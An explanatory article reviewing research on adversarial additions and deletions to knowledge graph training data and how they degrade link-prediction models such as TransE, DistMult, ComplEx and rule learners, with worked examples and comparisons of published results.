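# Robustness of knowledge graph completion models to adversarial edits

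## How completion models predict missing facts, and what an adversarial edit is

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each of which links two things, called entities, by a named relation. Freebase, Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO hold facts about people, places, films and companies, and WordNet holds facts about the meanings of English words. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Anna, bornIn, Lyon). The largest graphs contain millions of entities and billions of triples, but they are still missing many facts. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) notes that Freebase gives no place of birth for over 70% of its people and no ethnicity for over 99%.

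Knowledge graph completion, or link prediction, uses the facts already in a graph to predict the missing ones. A completion model learns patterns from a training graph, then answers questions such as (Emil, nationality, ?) by ranking the graph's entities as candidates. The models considered here have no information beyond the training graph, so anyone who can change the graph can change the answers. An adversarial edit is a triple added to or deleted from the training graph for that purpose. Since 2019, researchers have measured how much harm such edits do, and the harm varies a good deal with the kind of model.

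Take an invented graph of thirteen facts about five people:

| Relation | Recorded facts (head → tail) |
|---|---|
| bornIn | Anna → Lyon, Bruno → Lyon, Emil → Lyon, Carla → Turin, Dario → Turin |
| locatedIn | Lyon → France, Turin → Italy |
| nationality | Anna → France, Bruno → France, Dario → France, Carla → Italy |
| marriedTo | Anna → Dario, Emil → Carla |

Emil's nationality is missing. Most people would guess France because he comes from Lyon, but they would hesitate a little because his wife is Italian and Dario's case shows that birthplace does not always determine nationality.

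### Models that turn facts into vectors

An embedding model represents each entity and each relation as a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a score for any triple from its three vectors. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them until recorded triples score higher than false ones. The graph contains no triples marked as false, so the training procedure makes some by replacing the head or tail of a recorded triple with a random entity.

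Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), introduced TransE, the standard translation-based model. The relation's vector should carry the head's vector to the tail's:

$$\text{score}(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert$$

The bars stand for a distance, so the best possible score is zero. Suppose Emil sits at (1, 1) and the nationality vector is (2, 1). Their sum is (3, 2). If France sits at (3, 2), the triple (Emil, nationality, France) scores 0; if Italy sits at (3, 5), the Italian alternative scores −3. Training minimises

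$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma + d(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t}) - d(\mathbf{h}'+\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t}')\big)$$

where *d* is the distance and the primes mark the corrupted triple. The pushing stops once the corrupted triple is worse than the recorded one by the margin γ.

TransE rewards head vectors that land near the tail when the relation vector is added, which is a problem when many entities share a tail. Anna, Bruno and Dario all have French nationality, so training pulls their vectors towards the same point, even if they differ in other ways. Marriage is a problem because it is symmetric. The same vector must take Anna to Dario and Dario back to Anna, which is possible only if that vector is zero. Rossi and colleagues list one-to-many, many-to-one, symmetric and transitive relations as cases that TransE cannot handle correctly.

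Semantic-matching models multiply where TransE adds. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, proposed the simplest of them, DistMult:

$$\text{score}(h,r,t) = \sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k$$

Each position *k* in the vectors works like a feature, and the relation's weight on it determines how much it affects DistMult's score. A positive weight raises the score when the head and tail have the same sign at that position, and a negative weight raises it when they have opposite signs. On FB15k, a sample of Freebase, Yang and colleagues found that DistMult ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 57.7% of questions, compared with 53.9% for TransE.

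The order of multiplication makes no difference, so DistMult always gives (Anna, bornIn, Lyon) and (Lyon, bornIn, Anna) the same score. This symmetry does harm mainly in relations that link things of the same kind, such as WordNet's hypernym relation, which leads from "dog" to "animal". It matters less for bornIn because in practice nobody asks which entities were born in a person.

Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, repaired this with ComplEx, which keeps the multiplication but uses complex numbers:

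$$\text{score}(h,r,t) = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_k r_k\, h_k\, \bar{t}_k\Big)$$

Re takes the real part of the sum, and the bar flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part. Because the bar applies only to the tail, swapping head and tail can change the score. With a single feature, let the relation be *i*, the head 1 and the tail *i*. The score is *i* · 1 · (−*i*) = 1. After the swap, it is *i* · *i* · 1 = −1. In ComplEx, a relation whose vector is entirely real is still symmetric, as in DistMult. Trouillon and colleagues tested how models handle direction on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. TransE did badly, especially on the antisymmetric one.

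TransE, DistMult and ComplEx store a separate vector for each entity, while a graph-neural model computes an entity's vector from those of its neighbours. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such model, R-GCN. For each relation, a layer of R-GCN multiplies the vectors of Emil's neighbours under that relation by the relation's matrix and averages the results. It then adds these averages to a transformed copy of Emil's previous vector and applies a non-linear function to get the new one. After one layer, Emil's vector carries information from Lyon and Carla. After two, it also carries information from France and Italy, which the first layer added to the vectors for Lyon and Carla. R-GCN scores the final vectors with DistMult's formula, and on FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k, the combination improved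 on DistMult alone by 29.8%. CompGCN is a later model of the same family. An edit near Emil changes both the inputs from which such a model computes Emil's vector and the examples on which it trains.

### From a rule to a prediction

A rule-based model writes its regularities down. AnyBURL, the work of Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, starts from a recorded fact, takes a random walk through the graph from one of its entities, and replaces names along the path with variables. Starting from (Anna, nationality, France), the walk from Anna to Lyon to France gives

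$$\text{nationality}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{bornIn}(X,A),\ \text{locatedIn}(A,Y)$$

The conclusion is to the left of the arrow and the conditions are to the right, so the rule means that X has nationality Y if X was born in A and A is in Y.

The rule needs a weight, its confidence. In the counting definition this is the share of the cases meeting the conditions in which the graph records the conclusion. Five pairs meet the conditions of the birthplace rule: Anna, Bruno and Emil with France, Carla and Dario with Italy. The graph records the matching nationality for Anna, Bruno and Carla, so the confidence is 3/5, or 0.6. Anna's marriage suggests a rival rule:

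$$\text{nationality}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{marriedTo}(X,A),\ \text{nationality}(A,Y)$$

Two pairs meet these conditions, Anna with France and Emil with Italy, and the graph bears out only Anna's. The confidence is 0.5.

Both rules apply to Emil. The birthplace rule predicts France with a score of 0.6 and the marriage rule predicts Italy with 0.5, so France ranks first. If several rules predict the same candidate, AnyBURL scores it using only the rule with the highest confidence.

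Emil's missing nationality counted against both rules here, even though the task assumes that the graph is incomplete. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes the alternative used by AMIE, another rule learner, which counts a case as a failure only if the graph records a different answer for that person. This excludes Emil from both calculations. The birthplace rule's confidence rises to 3/4 and the marriage rule's to 1/1, so the prediction changes to Italy because of one couple. AnyBURL has two guards against such flukes. It smooths its confidences, which lowers them for rules based on few cases, and it discards any rule that reproduces fewer than two training facts. With only thirteen triples, the second guard would discard the marriage rule.

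Rules can also name particular entities. Meilicke and colleagues give the example that a person who lives in Germany speaks German, which may warrant a higher confidence than the general rule about countries and their official languages. Some rule-based models learn their confidences instead of computing them by counting. NCRL, for example, trains a neural network to predict which relation a chain of relations implies, and uses the network's attention scores as confidences, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*.

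### Measuring the answers

To test a model, researchers hold back some true facts before training. Each test fact yields two questions, one that hides the tail and one that hides the head. The model scores the candidates, and the rank of the correct entity is one plus the number of candidates with a higher score.

Some questions have several right answers. If the test fact is (Emil, nationality, France), the question (?, nationality, France) also has Anna, Bruno and Dario as correct answers, and a model that ranks them above Emil isn't wrong. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed removing every other recorded answer from the list before computing the rank. This filtered rank is now standard. The ranking also needs a rule for ties. Rossi and colleagues note that if the correct entity gets the best rank among those tied with it, a model that gives every entity the same score achieves perfect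 results.

Two summaries of the ranks appear in most of the literature. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Hits@10 is the share of questions whose correct answer ranks in the top ten. Here are five questions before and after a set of edits:

| Question | Rank before | 1/rank | Rank after | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 |
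| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.04 |
| **MRR** | | **0.38** | | **0.208** |
| **Hits@10** | **0.80** | | **0.60** | |

The relative drop is the loss divided by the starting value. For MRR it is (0.38 − 0.208) / 0.38, or 45%. For Hits@10 it is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 25%. The absolute drop is larger for Hits@10, at 0.20 compared with 0.172 for MRR.

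More than half of the loss in MRR comes from question 1, whose correct answer fell only one place. That fall did not affect Hits@10, which changed only because the correct answer to question 4 left the top ten. According to the general formula given by Eiter and colleagues, a fall from rank *i* to *i* + 1 lowers a question's reciprocal rank by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 0.5 from first place and less than 0.01 from tenth. An attack that moves correct answers out of first place can therefore lower MRR sharply while leaving Hits@10 unchanged.

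### Adding and deleting facts

In an experiment on adversarial edits, researchers usually train a model on the clean graph and use it to rank the answers to the test questions. They then choose the edits, apply them to the training graph, and retrain the model on the edited graph. Finally, they give the retrained model the same test questions and compare its rankings with the original ones. The test facts stay unchanged so that the two sets of rankings are comparable. The edits affect the answers only through what the retrained model has learned.

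Adversarial deletion removes true triples, and adversarial addition inserts false ones. The budget is the number of edits allowed, often given as a share of the training triples.

In the invented graph, a budget of one edit is enough to change the answer for Emil. Deleting (Bruno, nationality, France) lowers the birthplace rule's confidence, computed by plain counting, from 3/5 to 2/5, and Italy overtakes France as the answer, even though the deleted fact was about Bruno. Adding the false triple (Emil, bornIn, Turin) instead leaves the two countries tied at 0.5.

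Both edits belong to a targeted attack, which tries to change chosen predictions. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2025), describe the aim as raising or lowering the score of a particular fact, so a targeted attack may make a false fact seem more likely or a true one less likely. An untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy over all the test facts. In the version that Zhao and colleagues study, the attacker does not know the test facts. They argue that this is the more practical assumption, since someone who tampers with a shop's product graph cannot know which customers will receive which recommendations. The argument holds for general sabotage, but it is weaker for an attacker who wants to promote a particular product and therefore knows the target.

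Attackers also differ in what they can see. With the full parameters of the model, an attacker can read its vectors and estimate how far a given edit would move a given score. Someone who receives only the returned scores can put questions to the model and compare its answers, but has to work out the rest by trial. An attacker who has only the training graph must judge from its structure which facts matter. (All of them need some way to write to the graph, which is a separate matter from reading the model.)

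An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate on the same graph, choose edits that would damage the surrogate, and hope that they also damage the target. Zhao and colleagues used TransE as the surrogate when they adapted older targeted methods to their untargeted setting, and then measured the effect of the edits on seven different models.

### The two benchmark graphs

Zhao and colleagues ran those tests on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, two graphs that researchers commonly use to compare completion models. FB15k-237 comes from FB15k, which comes from Freebase and consists largely of facts about films, actors, awards and sport. WN18RR comes from WordNet, and its entities are word senses.

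| | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,541 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 237 | 11 |
| Training triples | 272,115 | 86,835 |
| Test triples | 20,466 | 3,134 |
| Training triples per entity | 18.7 | 2.1 |
| Edits in a 10% budget | 27,211 | 8,683 |

FB15k-237 and WN18RR replaced older versions that were too easy. In FB15k and its WordNet counterpart, WN18, many test facts were training facts reversed. For example, if the training graph held (animal, hyponym, dog), the test set might include (dog, hypernym, animal). Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, showed that a simple model that only detected inverse relations matched the best systems on both graphs. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen had already removed such relations from FB15k to make FB15k-237, and Dettmers and colleagues did the same for WN18 to make WN18RR. An attack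 that exploits inverse relations therefore has none to exploit in either newer graph, so *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) includes extra tests on the old WN18.

WN18RR's test set includes 212 entities that never occur in the training graph. Rossi and colleagues estimate that, as a result, no model could reasonably predict about 6.7% of the test facts. The test set is also small, so one percentage point of Hits@10 corresponds to only about 63 questions, compared with about 409 on FB15k-237.

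The effect of a 10% budget depends on how many triples each entity has. If each triple is counted for both of its entities, an average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 training triples, and deleting a tenth of the graph evenly would remove three or four of them. An average entity in WN18RR appears in only about four, so the same percentage would remove one triple from roughly two in every five entities, leaving each of those with about three.

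Zhao and colleagues tried edit budgets from 5% to 25%, or up to 68,028 edits on FB15k-237. Few people could slip that many false statements into a public graph unnoticed, so budgets of this size make more sense as a stress test, or as a stand-in for a poor-quality graph, than as a realistic attack by one person. Smaller attacks are easier to imagine, since anyone can edit Wikidata, and Zhao and colleagues say that graphs used in cybersecurity come under frequent malicious attack. Graphs can also be damaged without an attacker. Software that builds graphs automatically from text extracts some triples wrongly and misses others, and a model trained on the result can't distinguish these errors from deliberate ones. Both kinds of error can affect applications that rely on the graph. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a film search that fails to return *Titanic* because the triple naming its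 director is missing, and Sharma and colleagues describe a recommender that unfairly promotes certain items. These examples are illustrations, and neither paper reports how often malicious edits occur in working graphs.

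## The first attacks: changing one prediction by editing nearby facts

Research on attacking completion models with adversarial edits began with two papers in the spring of 2019. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) chose edits that would push an entity's vector in a harmful direction during retraining. In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) estimated how much one edit would change one prediction and searched for the edit with the largest effect. The papers appeared within weeks of each other, and both groups described their work as the first of its kind.

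Both attacks are targeted, and both assume that the attacker can read the trained model's vectors. The sure way to learn what an edit does is to make it and retrain the model, but there are too many possible edits to test each one this way. In YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities and 37 relations, an attacker could attach about 4.5 million head–relation pairs to a single tail. Both attacks therefore replace retraining with a calculation on the vectors of the model trained on the clean graph.

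### Moving an entity's vector

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score of the missing fact (Emil, nationality, France). The score depends on three vectors, one each for Emil, nationality and France. Zhang and colleagues did not try to change the relation's vector because a relation usually occurs in far more facts than an entity does. Freebase, for example, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relations. A few edits can therefore shift Emil's vector much more easily than the vector for nationality.

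The first step is to find the direction in which a small movement of Emil's vector lowers the target's score fastest. This is the opposite of the score's gradient:

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^* = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t})}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

Here *f* is the model's scoring function and ε sets the length of the step. The second step is to rank the possible edits by how much they should help training to make that movement. For deletions, the candidates are the recorded facts with Emil as head, and each gets the score

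$$\eta^- = f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{t}_i) - \lambda_1 f(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*,\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)$$

For additions, any relation and tail can follow Emil, and the two terms change places:

$$\eta^+ = \lambda_2 f(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*,\mathbf{r}_j,\mathbf{t}_j) - \lambda_3 f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}_j,\mathbf{t}_j)$$

The λs are weights. The attacker makes the edits with the highest scores until the budget runs out.

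In a small TransE example, every λ and the step length are set to 1. Emil is at (1, 1), the nationality vector is (2, 1) and France is at (3, 3). Adding the nationality vector to Emil gives (3, 2), one unit below France, so the target scores −1. Moving Emil down to (1, 0) lowers the score to −2, the largest drop a step of that length can produce.

Suppose an attacker wants to move Emil's vector from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Emil's two recorded facts are that he was born in Lyon and is married to Carla. The bornIn vector is (1, 0) and Lyon is at (2, 1), so the birthplace fact scores 0 now and would score −1 after the move. Deleting it has a benefit of 0 − (−1) = 1. The marriedTo vector is zero, as TransE requires for a symmetric relation, and Carla is at (1, 0), so the marriage fact scores −1 now and would score 0 after the move. Deleting it has a benefit of −1. The attacker should delete the birthplace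 fact, which holds Emil's vector where it is, and keep the marriage fact, which already pulls it downwards. The attacker could also add the false fact (Emil, bornIn, Turin). If Turin is at (2, 0), this fact scores −1 now and would score 0 after the move, so adding it has a benefit of 1.

These heuristic scores rank edits by whether they favour the desired movement, but they don't predict how far retraining will move the vector.

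Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three models: TransE, TransR, which extends TransE by projecting the entities' vectors into a separate space for each relation, and RESCAL, an older semantic-matching model that DistMult simplifies. The graphs were FB15k and WN18, and the targets were 100 test facts drawn at random from each. The budget for each target was four deletions or eight additions on FB15k, and one deletion or six additions on WN18. The researchers made all the edits at once, retrained, and measured the MRR on the targets:

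| Graph | Model | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
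| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

On WN18, deleting one well-chosen fact per target reduced TransE's MRR by 72% and RESCAL's by 95%. On FB15k, deleting four facts per target reduced the three models' MRR by between 25% and 32%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to WN18 having fewer facts per entity to constrain each vector.

Adding facts did less harm than deleting them, even when the attacker could make more additions. On WN18, RESCAL had the largest relative drop of the three models when the attacker deleted facts and the smallest when the attacker added them, so this experiment gives no single ranking of the models by robustness. On FB15k, additions chosen by the attack lowered TransE's MRR no more than random ones did.

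The attack needs little computation. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing the edits for one target took an average of 0.13 seconds for deletions and 3.36 seconds for additions, for which the researchers scored only a random sample of the candidates. They also describe the edit budgets as small enough to go unnoticed. That is harder to accept, because an average entity in WN18 appears in about seven training triples, and six additions nearly double that number.

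### Edits at one remove

The edits above are all direct, meaning that they change facts about an entity in the target itself. Someone who doubts a prediction about Emil would check those facts first, so Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect attack, which edits facts about other entities and relies on training to pass the effect along. For example, a false birthplace for Carla would move Carla's vector, and the marriage fact would then pull Emil's vector after it. The further away the edits are, the more facts a defender has to check, and even a defender who finds the false facts can't tell which prediction they were meant to change.

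The attacker plans this by working outwards from the target. They already know the desired shift in Emil's vector, so they next find the shift in Carla's vector that would make the marriage fact fit Emil's intended position better than his present one. They can repeat the calculation for Carla's neighbours, and so on along the chain. They score the edits at the far end for benefit as before, but subtract a penalty that grows with the number of facts attached to the entities along the way, because an entity with many other facts barely moves when one neighbour does and so blocks the edit's effect from reaching the target.

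In the experiments the chain was only one step long, and the attack was still much weaker than the direct one. On FB15k, 20 indirect deletions per target lowered MRR by 0.03 or 0.04, about half the drop from four direct deletions. On WN18, five indirect deletions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.35, while five random ones raised it to 0.44. If random edits can move the result by 0.05, a fall of 0.04 is weak evidence that the chosen edits caused it. The study's evidence for indirect attacks is weak overall, though indirect additions look a little better, since 20 per target lowered TransE's MRR on WN18 to 0.32.

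### Estimating an edit's effect without retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues called their method CRIAGE, for "Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits". It allows one edit per target, and the edited fact must have the same tail as the target.

One CRIAGE example, from YAGO3-10, concerns Violante of Bavaria, a seventeenth-century princess. The graph records that Ferdinand Maria was married to Princess Henriette and that Violante was his child. From this the model correctly predicts that Violante was also Henriette's child. CRIAGE identifies (Ferdinand Maria, hasChild, Violante) as the most important fact for this prediction. Removing it and retraining the model changes the predicted child to A.S.D. Astrea, an Italian football club. Keeping all the true facts but adding the false fact that Al Jazira Club, another football club, "plays for" Violante changes the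 prediction to New York.

To find such edits, CRIAGE estimates how far the tail's vector will move. In the models it covers, the score is the product of the tail's vector **t** and a vector **z** computed from the head and the relation. In DistMult, **z** is the head's vector multiplied by the relation's, position by position. Let **z′** be the corresponding vector for the fact the attacker wants to add, and let φ be the probability the trained model assigns to that fact.

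The derivation rests on what it means for training to finish. At that point the vector **t** sits where the loss, the quantity that training minimises, has zero slope. Adding a fact with the same tail adds a term to the loss and tilts the slope by −(1 − φ)**z′**, so **t** has to move until the slope is zero again. A Taylor approximation, which treats the slope as changing in a straight line over a short distance, gives the size of that move:

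$$\Delta\mathbf{t} \approx (1-\varphi)\,\big(H + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf{z}'\mathbf{z}'^{\top}\big)^{-1}\,\mathbf{z}'$$

The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to **t**, and measures how strongly the existing facts constrain the tail's embedding. The target's score then changes by **z** · Δ**t**. For a deletion, CRIAGE uses the same expression with a minus sign.

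Suppose each vector is a single number, with *z* = 1, *t* = 0.5, *z′* = −2 and *H* = 1. The target scores 0.5. The false fact scores −1, which corresponds to a probability φ of 0.27. The formula gives Δ*t* = −0.82, so the target's score falls to −0.32. If the tail appeared in many more facts and *H* were 10, the score would fall only to 0.36. The factor 1 − φ also limits the change, so a fact to which the model already gives a high probability moves the vector very little.

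The formula ignores changes to the vectors of the target's head and relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that these changes are negligible, because the edited fact directly affects only the target's tail, and that including them would take too much computation.

They checked the estimates against real retraining on two very small graphs, Nations, with 14 entities, and Kinship, with 104. For each of ten random targets, they removed the neighbouring facts one at a time, retrained the model each time, and ranked the facts by how much the target's score changed. The rank correlation between this ranking and CRIAGE's, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. For 200 random additions per target, it was 0.95 and 0.99. Ranking the facts by the model's own scores gave correlations close to zero, so a fact's score is a poor guide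 to how much the prediction depends on it.

Influence functions, a general statistical method for estimating the effect of one training example, did slightly better, at 0.99 in most cases. This comparison used vectors of ten numbers, and influence functions ran out of memory with longer ones. The researchers did not confirm CRIAGE's estimates with one-by-one retraining on the much larger graphs where they measured its attacks.

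### Searching for a false fact to add

For deletions, CRIAGE can try every candidate, since few recorded facts share the target's tail. For additions, it first ignores the graph and treats **z′** as a free vector, adjusting it step by step to lower the target's estimated score as far as possible. A decoder network, trained on vectors computed from known head-relation pairs, then converts the result into an actual head and relation.

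On pairs from the test sets, the decoder recovered both the head and the relation in 89.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model and graph. Decoding is harder in an attack, because the vector that the search produces may not be close to any real pair, whereas each test vector comes from one. The accuracy figures also don't measure how much of the estimated harm remains after decoding.

Most of the false facts CRIAGE generates are absurd. To lower the score of the fact that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, CRIAGE generated the false fact that Gmina Krzeszyce, a Polish district, has the gender Amsterdam. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that the additions tend to change the apparent type of the tail by linking it to a head and relation that belong with another type of entity. This works on a model that learns types only from the triples, but a graph that checked entity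 types would reject such facts.

### How DistMult and ConvE compared

Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked DistMult and ConvE. ConvE is a semantic-matching model that passes the head's and relation's vectors through a small neural network before multiplying by the tail's. The researchers added facts either to lower the true answer's score or to raise the score of the false answer ranked just behind it. In every test, raising the false answer's score reduced Hits@1 (the share of questions whose correct answer ranks first) more than lowering the true answer's score did. They attribute this to the graph holding no evidence about a false answer, which makes its score easier to change. The strongest version of the attack picks whichever addition has the larger estimated effect.

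They ran the attacks on all 5,000 test facts of each graph, and then on 100 "uncertain" facts that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. The table gives Hits@1 in per cent for the strongest version:

| Graph | Model | All facts: clean | All: random | All: CRIAGE | Uncertain: clean | Uncertain: random | Uncertain: CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 37.0 | 34.9 | 26.9 | 100 | 87.6 | 49.3 |
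| YAGO3-10 | ConvE | 41.2 | 38.4 | 31.9 | 100 | 83.0 | 54.8 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 93.1 | 91.1 | 77.9 | 100 | 90.4 | 72.7 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 93.3 | 90.1 | 79.1 | 100 | 89.7 | 78.4 |

Among predictions that were already close to changing, adding one false fact for each made half of the correct answers wrong. Across all the test facts, the share of correct answers fell by between 9 and 15 percentage points.

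Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that ConvE withstands designed attacks better, while DistMult withstands random ones better. Over all facts, the differences are only about one percentage point in either direction. On the uncertain facts, they are larger, at five or six points under CRIAGE. But each of those sets has only 100 facts and depends on the model's own margins, so the two models were not necessarily tested on the same facts. The search also uses a separate decoder for each model, and a less effective search would make a model look more robust.

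The paper's other comparison, that models trained on YAGO3-10 are more robust than those trained on WN18, depends on whether the loss is absolute or relative. DistMult lost 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18, but it started from 37.0 on YAGO3-10 and 93.1 on WN18. The relative drops are therefore 27% and 16%, which reverses the order. The order is also reversed for the uncertain facts.

### Using the method to explain predictions and find errors

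The calculation that finds a damaging deletion also identifies the fact a prediction most depends on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected these facts across YAGO3-10 and looked for patterns that held in more than 90% of cases. As in the Violante example, both models regularly inferred a person's child from their spouse's child. Some of the patterns were mistakes. For example, ConvE inferred a place's location from the neighbours of the region that contained it.

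A wrong fact should give little support to the facts around it, so the method can also search for errors. To test this, the researchers took 100 training facts, added one random false fact next to each, and retrained DistMult. For each of the 100, they then flagged the neighbouring fact whose removal would lower the training fact's score least. This found the false fact in 55% of cases when only its head was random, and in 42% when its relation was random too. Picking a neighbour at random found it in 19.7% of cases, and picking the neighbour with the lowest score found it in 26% and 16%, respectively.

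The test conditions favoured CRIAGE. It was run on the assumption that each neighbourhood contained exactly one error, and it had only about five facts on average to choose from. In a real graph, most neighbourhoods may contain no error, and a method that always flags something would flag many true facts. The planted errors were also random, so the test does not show whether CRIAGE could find false facts that an attacker had chosen deliberately.

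### Retests on other models and graphs

The two studies tested five embedding models in total, with no overlap, and neither tested a graph-neural or rule-based model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derived a version of their formula for TransE but did not test it. Both studies used WN18, whose reversed test facts make the results a poor guide to other graphs.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, tested both attacks under the same conditions on WN18RR and FB15k-237. For each model, they targeted up to 100 test facts that it ranked first, so every MRR started at 1.00, and they allowed one edit per target. On WN18RR, Zhang and colleagues' direct deletion cut TransE's MRR to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for deleting a random neighbouring fact, though this result rests on only 15 targets because TransE ranked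 so few test facts first. Against DistMult and ComplEx, Zhang and colleagues' deletion was no better than a random one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a benefit score built from differences suits models that add vectors better than models that multiply them.

That is hard to reconcile with the original result for RESCAL, another multiplicative model, which lost 95% of its MRR to the same attack. The two tests differed in the graph, the model and the choice of targets. The attack itself may also have differed, because Zhang and colleagues had released no code and Bhardwaj and colleagues had to write their own version. Neither paper shows which difference was responsible.

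CRIAGE's deletions lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.73, compared with 0.87 for random deletions, but its additions had almost no effect. CRIAGE could not run against the retested ConvE because its formula requires inverting a matrix that could not be inverted for that model, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had said the inversion was possible in practice.

Later attacks have outperformed both methods in most settings. Deletions that Bhardwaj and colleagues chose by comparing facts' vectors lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.25 in the same test, although against TransE they only roughly matched Zhang and colleagues' deletions. For additions, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* reports that false facts exploiting symmetry did more damage than either 2019 method in nearly every comparison. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations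 for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, chose their edits without reading the model's vectors, using only rules learned from the training graph.

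## Finding influential facts and exploiting relation patterns

The 2019 attacks estimate how an edit would move a model's vectors. In 2021, Peru Bhardwaj and three co-authors published two studies that choose edits in other ways. In the influence study, they looked for the training fact that most supports a prediction, then either deleted it or added a false fact to compete with it. In the pattern study, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, they added facts from which a model would infer a wrong answer. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Bhardwaj compared the two approaches, corrected some of the figures and gave examples of the edits.

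### What the two studies share

The researchers attacked DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. They assumed an attacker who can read the model's vectors and the whole training graph but can change only the graph, and only near the target. They made the edits for all targets at once and retrained the model with the same settings. The targets and budgets differed:

| | Influence study | Pattern study |
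|---|---|---|
| Targets | Test facts the model ranked first | Test facts the model ranked in the top ten |
| Targets per model, WN18RR | 100 (TransE: 15) | 1,195 to 1,369 |
| Targets per model, FB15k-237 | 100 | 3,342 to 5,359 |
| Edits per target | One deletion or one addition | Two additions (composition: four) |
| MRR on targets before the edits | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.92 on WN18RR, 0.61 to 0.63 on FB15k-237 |

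The pattern study has over a thousand targets, so its additions come to about 3% of WN18RR's training facts, or 6% for composition. Edits meant for one target can therefore affect many others. The influence study never made more than 100 edits.

The targets were chosen because they ranked first, so their ranks can only fall. Some ranked first through the luck of one training run, so retraining would lower the MRR even without an attack. On FB15k-237, deleting 100 facts at random from anywhere in the graph, about one in 2,700, reduced the MRR on the targets by 25% to 37%. Most of that fall is probably variation between training runs, since so small a change can hardly have done that much damage. On WN18RR, the same test reduced the MRR by only 1% to 7%. The starting MRR of 1.00 is therefore a fair reference point for WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 random edits are a better baseline for judging an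 attack.

### Three ways to find a supporting fact

The influence study scores every training fact that shares an entity with the target and picks the highest-scoring one. It tries three kinds of score.

The simplest way to find influential facts is to compare vectors. DistMult sums a series of products to score a fact, and those products, one for each embedding dimension, can serve as a vector for the whole fact. In TransE, the corresponding vector is −(**h** + **r** − **t**). If two facts have similar vectors, the model computes their scores in similar ways, so training on one may have helped it learn the other.

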